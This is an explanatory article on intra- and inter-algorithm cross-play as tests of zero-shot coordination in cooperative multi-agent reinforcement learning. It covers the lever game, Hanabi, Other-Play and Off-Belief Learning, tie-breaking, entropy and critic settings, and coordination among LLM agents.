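# Intra-algorithm and inter-algorithm cross-play as tests of cooperation with unfamiliar agents

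## Why cooperation with strangers needs its own test

Cross-play tests whether an artificial agent can cooperate with partners it did not train with. The tester pairs agents that learned a cooperative task separately and records the team's score. The method comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers in that field had long reported the self-play score, which an agent gets with its training partner, often a copy of itself. That score can be a very poor guide to how well the agent works with other partners. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 points. One type of agent averaged 23.97 points with its training partner and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the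 same algorithm.

### Games, policies and seeds

The games in this research are fully cooperative, so all players share one score. Each player usually sees only some of the relevant information. The standard formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the game, the actions open to each player, what each player observes, how the state changes after the players act, and the shared reward.

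A policy is a rule that takes an agent's own history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each action currently available. The two players on a team share one score, and its expected value, which papers write as J(π¹, π²), depends on both policies. A low score therefore does not show which agent was at fault, or whether either was.

A training run typically starts from a neural network with random weights. The program plays a great many games and adjusts the weights towards choices that led to higher scores. Several parts of this process are random, including the starting weights, the deal of the cards and the moves an agent makes to explore, and a number called the seed fixes all this randomness. Two runs of identical code with different seeds can end in different policies, and both can be excellent.

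In self-play training, one learning program controls every player. This works well for purely competitive two-player games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that even if such a game has many equilibria (combinations of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), they are interchangeable, so a player can take its policy from any of them without losing value. Cooperative games don't guarantee this, and players from two different perfect teams may do very badly together.

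*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve left or right to avoid a collision. Robots from the same training run settle on one side and never crash. Each run settles on a side at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time when they meet. "Swerve right" is a convention, an arbitrary agreement about what an action means or which of several equally good options to take.

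### The lever game

Hu and colleagues isolate the problem with a small game. Two players who cannot talk each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing. The levers have no labels or positions that the players could have agreed on beforehand, so nothing distinguishes the nine better levers from one another.

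Self-play training finds a perfect solution, in which both players always pull the same one of the nine levers that pay 1, but which lever they settle on depends on the seed. If players from two separate runs are paired, the chance that both learned the same lever is one in nine, so their expected score is about 0.11. They would match every time if both chose the lever that pays 0.9, since it is the only one a player can single out from the rules alone. Training for the best self-play score would never select that lever, because it pays less than the others.

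As this reasoning predicts, Hu and colleagues found in an experiment with 30 seeds that self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Agents trained with Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' own method, scored 0.9 both with their training partners and with strangers. Their score with strangers was nearly 0.8 higher than that of the self-play agents.

### Hanabi

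Most of the quantitative results in this field come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's hand except their own. In the two-player game, each hand has five cards.

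On their turn a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in a partner's hand that have it. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers a token, and the player draws a replacement.
- **Play a card.** If the card comes next in its colour's stack, it stays on the table. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.

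A Hanabi team scores one point for each card in the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0, but much of the earlier research counted the cards played before the failure. Bard and colleagues note that the choice hardly matters in self-play, where partners seldom misread each other, but matters considerably with unfamiliar partners. A pair that places 15 cards and then loses its last life scores 0 under the published rules and 15 under the other convention, so Hanabi scores from papers with different conventions cannot be compared directly.

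Hints are scarce by design. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game, which is too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) distinguish this literal content, which they call grounded information, from meaning that depends on a convention. If a partner says that a card is green, the card is green, whoever the partner is. If the team has agreed to reveal a card's colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this", but only between players who share that convention.

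Self-play agents develop these conventions by chance during training, as each side adapts to the other's random habits. Suppose early in a run one player happens to hint blue a few times when the partner's leftmost card is playable, and the partner happens to play that card. The score goes up, so training strengthens both habits, and after enough games "blue" means "play your leftmost card". *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives this convention as an example of a trick that raises self-play scores but doesn't help an unfamiliar partner.

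Some of this arbitrariness is the same as in the lever game. Swapping two colours throughout the deck leaves Hanabi unchanged, so for any policy that uses blue in this way, there is an equally good one that uses red. Five colours allow 120 such relabellings. But conventions can also differ in ways that swapping colours doesn't explain. Bard and colleagues looked at separate runs of one algorithm that had reached similar scores. In one run, the agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was probably safe to discard, while in another, the different colours indicated which card to play. A player who learned the first convention may misread a hint from the second and discard a card the team needs.

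### Reading a cross-play matrix

Researchers present cross-play results in a square grid. Each row stands for the agent in the first seat, each column stands for the agent in the second, and each cell gives that pair's average score over many games. The table below shows invented scores at two-player Hanabi for three training runs, A, B and C, of one algorithm.

| First seat | With A in second seat | With B in second seat | With C in second seat |
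|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 24 | 10 | 3 |
| **B** | 12 | 23 | 4 |
| **C** | 1 | 6 | 22 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, where each agent plays with its own training partner. Their mean is (24 + 23 + 22) / 3 = 23. All the other cells pair strangers. Each pair of strangers appears twice, because either agent can sit in the first seat, and the two results need not agree. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of a pair as the average over the two seatings:

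XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A first, B second) + J(B first, A second)]

For A and B this gives (10 + 12) / 2 = 11, for A and C it gives 2, and for B and C it gives 5. The mean of these three values is 6, the same as the mean of the six off-diagonal cells. The self-play/cross-play gap is the self-play mean minus this value, here 23 − 6 = 17 points. A large gap suggests that the agents depend on conventions specific to their own runs.

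The means don't show how scores differ between pairs. In the invented grid, A and B do tolerably well together and C does badly with both, yet a grid with 6 in every off-diagonal cell would have the same cross-play mean and the same gap. A small guessing game in the Off-Belief Learning paper provides a real example of this. One player, Alice, sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can signal to her partner Bob with a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet himself, or leave the game and earn 1 point. Bob can then guess, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or leave and earn half a point.

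Hu and colleagues trained ten self-play teams on this game and cross-played them all, which produced a checkerboard of scores. In some runs the lit lamp meant "dog" and in the others it meant "cat", so about half of the pairings earned +10 and the rest −10. The average was therefore close to zero, though no pairing earned that score. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning instead gave up points to remove the barrier, and they earned 5 in every pairing, whether or not they had trained together.

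Evaluations should also report the scores alongside the gap, because agents can be equally mediocre with every partner. The same paper includes Hanabi agents trained by k-level reasoning, in which each new agent learns to play with the agent one level below it. These agents averaged 16.97 in self-play and 17.17 in cross-play, so they had no drop. The most advanced Off-Belief Learning agents had a gap of about a third of a point but cooperated far better with one another, averaging 23.76 in cross-play.

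### Two ways of choosing the strangers

The agents in the grid's rows and columns can come from different algorithms. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) gave separate names to two tests that people had tended to call simply "cross-play". Intra-algorithm cross-play pairs agents from independent runs of one training algorithm. Inter-algorithm cross-play pairs an agent with partners trained by other algorithms. In practice, these partners come from a panel, the finite set of partner agents the tester uses to score the agent being tested.

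The two tests correspond to an older distinction between two research problems. Intra-algorithm cross-play corresponds to zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner from the first episode, usually where both sides trained for that purpose. Inter-algorithm cross-play corresponds to ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with whatever partners turn up, without assuming anything about how they came to play as they do.

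Even in the lever game, which has a single move, the best policy for one kind of stranger can be the worst for another. If the stranger has also prepared for strangers, and reasons in the same way, the right choice is the lever with a reward of 0.9. But Treutlein and colleagues consider a partner drawn from a population of ordinary self-play agents. Each of those agents pulls one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, so choosing the 0.9 lever gets nothing. The best response, meaning the policy that scores highest with a given partner or population of partners, is to pull any of the nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11.

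### The algorithms that recur

Most of the agents in these comparisons come from a few training algorithms. The first four entries below follow the descriptions in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019), which introduced SAD and trained it on Hanabi. "Value" here means the total future score that an agent expects after an action.

| Algorithm | What it does |
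|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning (IQL) | Each agent learns the value of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment. |
| Value decomposition networks (VDN) | The agents learn one value for the whole team, computed as the sum of a contribution from each agent. |
| Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) | During training, each agent sees the move its partner actually made and also the move the partner currently rates best, so random exploration does not obscure the partner's signals. |
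| Auxiliary task (AUX) | An addition to SAD. In Hanabi the agent also learns to predict whether its own unseen cards are playable, discardable or neither for certain. |
| Other-Play (OP) | Training relabels the game at random for each partner, for instance by shuffling the colours in Hanabi, so that conventions resting on those labels stop paying off. |
| Off-Belief Learning (OBL) | The agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy, at first a random one, had made them, while it assumes sensible play from now on. Repeating the process with the resulting policy gives higher levels. |
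| Any-Play (AP) | One agent learns to play in many distinguishable styles, and its partner learns to recognise and accommodate them. Only the partner takes part in the tests. |

Researchers often combine these methods and join the names with a plus sign, so SAD+AUX+OP is SAD with both the auxiliary task and Other-Play. Lucas and Allen class IQL, VDN and plain SAD as algorithms not designed for cooperation with strangers. Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning and Any-Play were all designed for that purpose. The auxiliary task is harder to classify because it began as an optional aid to learning in SAD, but Hu and colleagues found that it also improves cross-play, which they attribute to agents relying more on grounded information.

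## What cross-play within one algorithm measures

Intra-algorithm cross-play scores a training algorithm rather than any single agent. Runs of an algorithm end in some policies more often than in others, so the algorithm defines a probability distribution over policies. Lucas and Allen define both the self-play score and the cross-play score as averages over this distribution. With Π for the distribution and J for a team's expected score, the definitions are:

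Self-play score = E[J(π, π)], where π is one draw from Π

Intra-algorithm cross-play score = E[J(π, π′)], where π and π′ are two independent draws from Π

The formulas differ only in the number of draws. An algorithm that returned the same policy on every run would get the same score on both tests, whether that policy was good or bad.

Many training runs produce a separate policy for each seat, and some games have more than two players. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) generalize cross-play to these cases in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. For a game with n players, they take n runs, fill each seat from a different run, and average over all the ways of assigning runs to seats.

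They also use a small game in which self-play and cross-play rank algorithms differently. Two players each pick one of three actions at the same time and share the reward:

| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player picks 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Player picks 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player picks 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best self-play teams either both pick action 1 or both pick action 2, and earn 2. If runs are equally likely to end in either solution, agents from two runs agree half the time, so the cross-play score is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. An algorithm that always settled on action 3 would earn 1 on both tests, which is one point worse in self-play and one point better in cross-play.

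More generally, suppose an algorithm's runs fall equally often into k conventions, and a pair scores v if both agents have the same convention and w if they don't. The cross-play score is then v/k + w(1 − 1/k). In the lever game, k is 9, v is 1 and w is 0, so self-play agents score 1/9 in cross-play.

### Running the test

Nobody can write down the distribution Π for a large neural network, so researchers estimate the score from a handful of runs:

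1. Fix the algorithm, the game and the settings that all runs will share.
2. Train several teams in separate runs, each with its own seed.
3. Split up the teams and form new ones whose members come from different runs.
4. Let each new team play many games without further training, and average its scores.
5. Average over all the new teams, which gives the mean of the off-diagonal cells in the cross-play matrix.

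In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and had every team play 5,000 games. For their Other-Play experiments, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents per algorithm, with three seeds for each of four neural network designs, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The cross-play scores in the Other-Play experiments therefore reflect small differences in network design as well as in seed.

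Twelve runs make 66 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each run appears in 11 of them. A single unusual run can shift the mean considerably. When Hu and colleagues left out the worst of their twelve SAD+OP agents, the cross-play score rose from 15.32 to 18.28. Wolski and colleagues point out that the usual confidence intervals assume independence, which reusing runs violates. To estimate the error, they use each run in only one pairing within an implementation, a method from Forkel and colleagues, so twelve runs yield only six pairs. Forkel and colleagues kept the older method for their Hanabi results, partly because a single two-player run took more than 40 hours.

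### The designers' question

The test makes most sense as a simulation of a situation that Hu and colleagues describe. Several designers separately build agents that will have to cooperate in games nobody knows in advance. The designers cannot coordinate their agents' policies, but they can agree on a learning rule, and they must decide which one to use. Hu and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars from different firms that meet in new traffic situations every day.

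In the setup Treutlein and colleagues describe, each designer trains a whole team with the agreed algorithm and keeps only one of its agents. The kept agents then play a single episode together. In intra-algorithm cross-play, each separate training run represents a different designer.

As is usual in zero-shot coordination, the strangers here have also trained to cooperate with strangers. This means an agent's partner is part of the same agreement, so the score doesn't measure how well the agent cooperates with partners outside it.

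The term "zero-shot coordination" can obscure this restriction. Cui and colleagues note that the Other-Play paper used the term both informally and for a specific technical setting. They reserve it for the technical setting, in which the goal is to maximise intra-algorithm cross-play. Agents reported to set a record in zero-shot coordination in this sense may not have been tested with any partner from outside their own algorithm.

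### The Other-Play objective

Hu and colleagues' own answer to the designers' question is Other-Play. It relies on the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings of its states, observations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi they use swaps of the colours. If Φ is the set of symmetries and φ(π²) is the second player's policy after relabelling φ, the objectives of self-play and Other-Play are:

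Self-play: choose π to maximise J(π¹, π²)

Other-Play: choose π to maximise E[J(π¹, φ(π²))], with φ drawn uniformly from Φ

In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine levers that give a reward of 1 and leave the 0.9 lever where it is. A team that always pulls one particular lever of the nine has a self-play value of 1. Under the Other-Play objective, its value falls to 1/9, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. A team that always pulls the 0.9 lever keeps its value of 0.9, because relabelling doesn't affect that lever.

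Mixing the two strategies doesn't help. If the players pull the 0.9 lever with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is 0.9pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/9, which is highest when p and q are both 1. Every successful Other-Play run therefore produces agents that pull the 0.9 lever, so agents from separate runs earn 0.9 when paired.

Other-Play simulates cross-play during training by using a relabelled copy in place of a stranger. Hu and colleagues prove that a team's Other-Play value equals its expected score when each player independently adopts a randomly relabelled version of its policy. Applying the same relabelling to both players doesn't change their score. The proof therefore applies one random relabelling to both players, in addition to the partner's own, which makes their labels independent and leaves the expected score unchanged. The objective thus equals the cross-play score of an algorithm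 whose runs all find the same solution up to a change of labels.

They argue from this result that Other-Play is the best rule for the designers to adopt. They define a meta-equilibrium as a choice of learning rule for each designer where no designer gains by being the only one to switch. They claim that two designers who both use Other-Play are in the best possible meta-equilibrium. They reason that because the game has no labels, any learning rule must produce all relabelled versions of a policy equally often. Among such mixtures, they say, Other-Play finds the one with the highest return.

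Other-Play is the best equilibrium in the lever game, but not the only one. If one designer uses Other-Play, the other would score 0 by switching to self-play. Two designers who both use self-play are also in equilibrium, because one who moved alone to the 0.9 lever would lower the expected score from 1/9 to 0. The designers need the agreement to get from the poor equilibrium to the good one.

In Hanabi, adding Other-Play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left self-play at about 24. Adding the auxiliary task as well raised cross-play to 22.07. Other-Play still allowed some private conventions. For example, one SAD+OP agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works however the colours are shuffled.

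### A cheap proxy and a necessary condition

Most people who build cooperative agents care about more than partners trained with the same algorithm. Hu and colleagues give two reasons why the cross-play score within one algorithm should also matter to someone who wants agents that can play with people.

They call cross-play a "cheap proxy" for a method's potential with human players. They argue that if agents from separate runs of one method cannot cooperate with one another, those agents are unlikely to cooperate with agents from a different process, let alone with people. The test needs no volunteers and no agents from other laboratories, although the training can take days.

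The argument assumes that a partner trained with the same algorithm is about the easiest unfamiliar agent to cooperate with. This is plausible because the two agents share a training method, network design and reward. A low score therefore suggests that a method will also do badly with people, so a tester can drop it before paying for a human trial. A high score removes only one reason for doubt. If two methods both score well, the argument doesn't imply that the one with the higher score will do better with people.

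Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim, that high cross-play is a "necessary condition" for playing well with people, when they report methods that failed. They tried training populations of agents and two ideas from behavioural game theory, cognitive hierarchies and k-level reasoning, but none produced high cross-play scores in Hanabi. However, the k-level agents in the later Off-Belief Learning paper averaged about 17 points, so a low score can reflect how an idea was implemented rather than the idea itself.

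The claim does hold for simple matching games. Suppose a pair earns 1 if both partners use the same convention and 0 if they don't. Let p(c) be the probability that a run of the algorithm ends in convention c, and q(c) the share of people who use it. The algorithm's average score with people is the sum of p(c)q(c), which is at most the largest p(c). Its cross-play score is the sum of p(c)², which is at least the square of the largest p(c). An algorithm that averages 0.9 with people must therefore score at least 0.81 in cross-play.

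This bound applies to the algorithm's average, so a single agent can fall outside it. Self-play robots swerve left in some runs and right in others. A designer who knows that people swerve right can pick a robot that also swerves right, and it will never crash into them.

The bound also fails when partners need to do different things. An agent that always lets its partner go first through a narrow doorway works perfectly with people who step forward, but two copies of it wait forever. An algorithm that produced this agent on every run would get the top score with such people and the bottom score in cross-play. High cross-play is therefore reasonable to expect of an algorithm that works well with people, but not strictly necessary.

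There is much less evidence for the converse, that high cross-play scores predict success with people. In Hu and colleagues' small human trial, the Other-Play agent did better than a self-play agent, but a comparison of two agents cannot establish a general rule.

### Several best policies

Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof that Other-Play is optimal. They first formalized the designers' situation as a label-free coordination game, in which each designer receives the same game with randomly shuffled labels and applies a learning algorithm to it. The resulting policies are translated back to the original labels, and the score is the expected score of a team with one agent from each designer. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that gives the highest score when every designer uses it.

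Hu and colleagues implicitly assumed that the Other-Play objective has a single best policy. Treutlein and colleagues give a counterexample with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the team earns 1 if both players pull the same lever and loses 1 otherwise. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

The players have no way to agree on a lever in the first round, so they choose at random. If they happen to match, they can match again in the second round in two ways. Both can repeat their choice, or both can switch to the other lever. If they missed each other, they choose at random again. The expected totals are:

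| First round | Same rule (both repeat or both switch) | Different rules (one repeats, one switches) |
|---|---|---|
| Match, probability ½ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Miss, probability ½ | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| **Expected total** | **0.5** | **−0.5** |

"Repeat" and "switch" are equally good under the Other-Play objective, and relabelling the levers does not turn one into the other. If half the runs learn each rule, the cross-play score is 0. In experiments, Treutlein and colleagues found that some Other-Play runs learned one rule and some learned the other, and that agents from different runs were often incompatible. They suggest that the same flaw may explain SAD+OP's gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi, a gap that might otherwise be attributed to imperfect training.

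They fix this by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, calculates a tie-breaking score for each and keeps the policy with the highest score. To calculate the scores, all designers use the same neural network, whose random weights they generate from a fixed seed. The network assigns an essentially arbitrary value to each record of play, and a policy's score is the average value of the games it produces. Before applying the network, the designers replace the labels in each record with numbers in order of appearance, so that a designer's private labels don't affect the result.

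Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with tie-breaking is an optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem. In their experiments, it also came close to the best possible cross-play score when choosing among up to 32 candidate policies.

They do not regard this as a success for zero-shot coordination, because the designers now rely on an arbitrary agreement about which policy to prefer, which the problem was supposed to rule out. Some tie-breaks would be acceptable. A central authority might recommend one, or designers might share a natural preference for simplicity that favours "repeat" over "switch". But the formal problem does not distinguish these from a tie-break that uses a random network.

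A second game shows that there may be no sensible policy to choose when breaking ties. It has two matching rounds like those above, followed by a round in which only one player has a task, which is enough to tell the players apart. The best policies under the Other-Play objective use this difference to designate one player, who switches levers if the first round fails to match, while the other player repeats its choice. Treutlein and colleagues consider the choice of player arbitrary and would prefer both to choose at random again. The random policy would lower the expected total from 2 to 1.5, so no optimal algorithm for the label-free problem could learn it.

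They therefore propose a revised problem in which designers can agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but cannot share random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then independently writes an implementation and trains an agent on a randomly chosen game. Treutlein and colleagues concede that the line between a high-level idea and an implementation detail is vague, and offer no formal version.

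### Conventions inside the specification

Standard intra-algorithm cross-play is far more permissive than the revised problem. The runs normally share code, parameters and labels, and differ only in their seed. An algorithm can therefore score highly because its designer wrote a convention into its specification, deliberately or not.

In the lever game, the rule "pull the first lever on the list that pays 1" would earn a perfect cross-play score of 1, more than Other-Play's 0.9. It works only because the list is in the same order in every run. Shuffling the list separately for each run would lower the score to 1/9. A tester can therefore catch such conventions by randomising the labels, as Treutlein and colleagues did in their experiments.

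Their tie-breaking network would pass that check because it ignores labels by design. Designers who generate it from the same seed earn 0.5 in the two-round game, but they would average 0 if they used different seeds and each network was equally likely to favour "repeat" or "switch". To expose this dependence on a shared seed, a tester has to vary something the specification normally fixes.

Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with a standard algorithm and varied its entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. With a coefficient of 0.01, two-player agents scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With 0.05, the self-play score was almost the same, at 24.48, but the cross-play score rose to 24.45. Forkel and colleagues also prove that, for an idealised form of training, a high enough coefficient leads every run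 to the same policy.

That policy may not be a good one. In a version of the cat-or-dog game where showing Bob the pet takes 8 points off the score, the best policy that doesn't depend on an arbitrary signal earns 2 points. With enough entropy to prevent such signals, Alice instead leaves the game for 1 point. All the runs learn this policy, so the gap between self-play and cross-play disappears.

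A preference for high entropy sounds like a high-level idea, but an entropy coefficient of 0.05 is a parameter, and designers in the revised problem could not share parameters. Forkel and colleagues found that Hanabi agents trained with different coefficients were almost perfectly compatible when both values were high and close together. Designers would therefore need to agree on a rough range, but not an exact value.

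The most direct check is to have several groups implement an algorithm from its description alone. Wolski and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but consider it prohibitively expensive. They instead vary code-level details within one project, which for Other-Play gave almost the same score as varying only the seed.

Shared conventions are even harder to keep out of agents built on large language models, since copies of one model share the same training. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave such agents a written description of the cat-or-dog game. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the lit lamp to mean "cat", so two copies could cooperate, but it did badly with other models. In one game, it wrote in its reasoning trace that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, but it signalled anyway, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took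 the light to mean "dog". Hayler and colleagues classify pairing two copies as self-play, but a tester who counted the copies as separate runs of one algorithm would have recorded successful cross-play.

Newer models do not reliably avoid the problem. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to choose the safe option of showing Bob the pet, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

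Hayler and colleagues' counterpart to the designers' shared learning rule is a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text that independent developers would all add to their agents' instructions. Their hand-written version tells agents to avoid any signal that they could replace with an equivalent one. With this text, agents built on different models consistently paid to show Bob the pet and earned 5. The text was too restrictive in games where partners have to form a convention as they play, because the agents kept choosing the safe option. The content of such a text matters as much as the score it produces, because agents given a text that simply stated that a lit lamp means "cat" would have earned 10 through the kind of arbitrary agreement that Treutlein and colleagues wanted to exclude.

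## How much independently trained runs differ

An intra-algorithm score depends on what the tester varies between runs. The narrowest version changes only the seed. A wider version also changes the neural network's design, and the widest changes details of the training code that the algorithm's description doesn't specify. Scores from different versions can differ widely. For SAD in two-player Hanabi, three papers give cross-play scores of 2.52, 4.5 and 14.12 points.

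### Four network designs

The lowest of these scores comes from Hu and colleagues' Other-Play experiment, which covered four network designs with three seeds each. All the networks contain two LSTM layers, which give the agent a memory by carrying information forward from earlier turns. The designs differ in whether one or two ordinary layers come before the LSTM layers, and in whether a residual connection lets information bypass the LSTM layers.

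| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD+OP | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD+AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD+AUX+OP | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores span almost 20 points. Adding Other-Play to SAD+AUX raises the cross-play score by 4.4 points with all twelve runs included, but by only 1.4 points with each method's worst run excluded.

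Agreement also depended on the network design. The SAD+OP agents with the simplest design (one ordinary layer and no shortcut) cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Hu and colleagues report that different strategies emerged as the networks grew more complicated. Each design had only three runs, so the evidence about any one design is weak. Only 12 of the 66 pairs share a design, so the average score of 15.32 mostly describes cooperation between agents with different networks.

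Hu and colleagues traced one SAD failure to clashing conventions. One agent hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card in its hand, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

They also warn against comparing scores from experiments with different amounts of variation. In another attempt, they trained two populations of four agents each. Pairs from the same population averaged about 23.5 points and pairs from different populations about 20, well above the 15.32 of SAD+OP. However, the settings of the two populations differed much less than those of the twelve SAD+OP runs. The two populations also used colour hints in very different ways, and they did well together only because they seldom gave such hints.

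### Three scores for SAD

The three published SAD scores come from different sets of runs:

| Source | Number of SAD runs | What differed between runs | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 12 | Seed and network design | 2.52 |
| Lucas and Allen | 25 | Seed, network design and the project that trained them | 4.5 |
| *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* | 10 | Seed | 14.12 |

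Lucas and Allen's average for SAD is 4.5 rather than 2.52 because they combined Hu and colleagues' twelve runs with thirteen from the original SAD paper for a larger comparison of 128 agents. Both groups probably scored games the same way, since their results for SAD+OP and SAD+AUX+OP, for which they used the same agents, match to the first decimal place. If the twelve SAD runs again averaged 2.52 with one another, the pairs that included at least one of the thirteen added runs must have averaged about 5.1.

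The score of 14.12 is harder to explain. An obvious explanation is that agents with the same network design tend to learn the same conventions, and one of Hu and colleagues' results is consistent with this. For their trial with people, they used a self-play agent from the original SAD paper that averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in seed. But they chose this agent for its cross-play score, so a typical run would do worse, and the agent may have been trained with the auxiliary task.

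The policy-similarity paper's other results do not fit this explanation. Adding Other-Play to SAD lowered the cross-play score from 14.12 to 11.35 in that paper, but raised it from 2.52 to 15.32 in Hu and colleagues' experiment. If sharing a network design were the only difference between the experiments, SAD+OP should also have scored higher than in the earlier one, but it scored about four points lower.

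The drop from 14.12 to 11.35 is about 2.2 times the combined standard error, so for SAD alone it could be partly chance. However, Other-Play also lowered the scores of the two other algorithms in the paper, from 13.55 to 11.93 for IQL and from 7.70 to 6.11 for VDN, so a common cause seems more likely than chance in all three. One possible cause is the length of training. Every method was trained for 500 epochs (fixed blocks of training), but Other-Play agents have to cope with many relabelled versions of the game and may have needed longer. The paper gives no self-play scores for these agents, which would help show whether they had learned the game equally well. It also does not describe the network or state how games were scored when the team lost its last life.

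The disagreement changes how the algorithms rank. SAD has the highest cross-play score of the three basic algorithms in the policy-similarity paper but the lowest in Lucas and Allen's results, with 4.5 against 8.1 for VDN and 11.9 for IQL. The scores for VDN and IQL are similar in both papers, so most of the discrepancy is in SAD's score. A cross-play score for SAD therefore means little without a description of the runs that produced it.

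### Entropy and the critic

Some of the strongest effects come from settings that a reader might pass over as technical detail. The previous section described how Forkel and colleagues raised two-player cross-play from 15.45 to 24.45 by increasing the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05. They used independent PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts each agent's action probabilities directly. With more players, the effect is larger still:

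| Players | Low entropy: self-play | Low entropy: cross-play | High entropy: self-play | High entropy: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low entropy coefficient is 0.01 throughout, and the high one is 0.05 for three and four players and 0.08 for five. The collapse at low entropy is likely because each player comes from a different training run, so a larger team has more conventions to reconcile.

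An agent trained with high entropy will sometimes make a poor move, because training keeps its choices random. Forkel and colleagues avoid most of these mistakes by having the agent always take its most probable action once training is over. This works if the agent has learned to rank its actions correctly, even when their probabilities are close together. In Yokai, however, a cooperative memory game in which players look at hidden cards and try to group them by colour, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when entropy was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

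The amount of entropy needed also depends on the network. Networks without memory, which see only the latest observation, needed much higher entropy coefficients than LSTM networks to become compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that agents without memory must convey more information with each move and so depend on very specialised conventions. Hu and colleagues found that their simplest networks agreed best, but all four of their designs had memory, so the finding doesn't extend to simple networks in general.

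A second influential setting concerns the critic, a part of the network that predicts how many more points the team will score. Training uses these predictions to judge whether an action was better or worse than expected. A number called λ controls how far it relies on the critic rather than on the points the team went on to score. At 0 it relies heavily on the critic, and at 1 it gives full weight to the actual outcomes. With an entropy coefficient of 0.05, four runs per setting gave these results in two-player Hanabi:

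| λ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.45 | 20.09 |
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

For values of λ between 0.5 and 0.95, self-play scores hardly change, while cross-play scores range from 8 points to more than 24. Forkel and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors, which need not respect the symmetries of the game. If the critic in one run happens to overrate blue hints, the agent will favour them, although the rules give no reason to, and its partner can learn to treat that preference as meaningful. A higher λ weakens the effect of these errors but makes the training signal noisier, and at λ = 1 the agents learned to play much less well.

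Forkel and colleagues accidentally tested how repeatable cross-play scores are by training two sets of four runs with apparently identical settings, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and a λ of 0.9. One set averaged 15.45 in cross-play and the other 22.78. The same comparison at an entropy coefficient of 0.05 gave 24.45 and 24.48. Four runs can be enough when an algorithm nearly always finds compatible policies, but they give a very unstable estimate when it doesn't.

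### How precise the average is

Testers can measure one pair's score almost exactly, because 5,000 games of Hanabi take about a quarter of a second with Forkel and colleagues' code. A training run takes days, so testers have few runs to compare, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from that small number.

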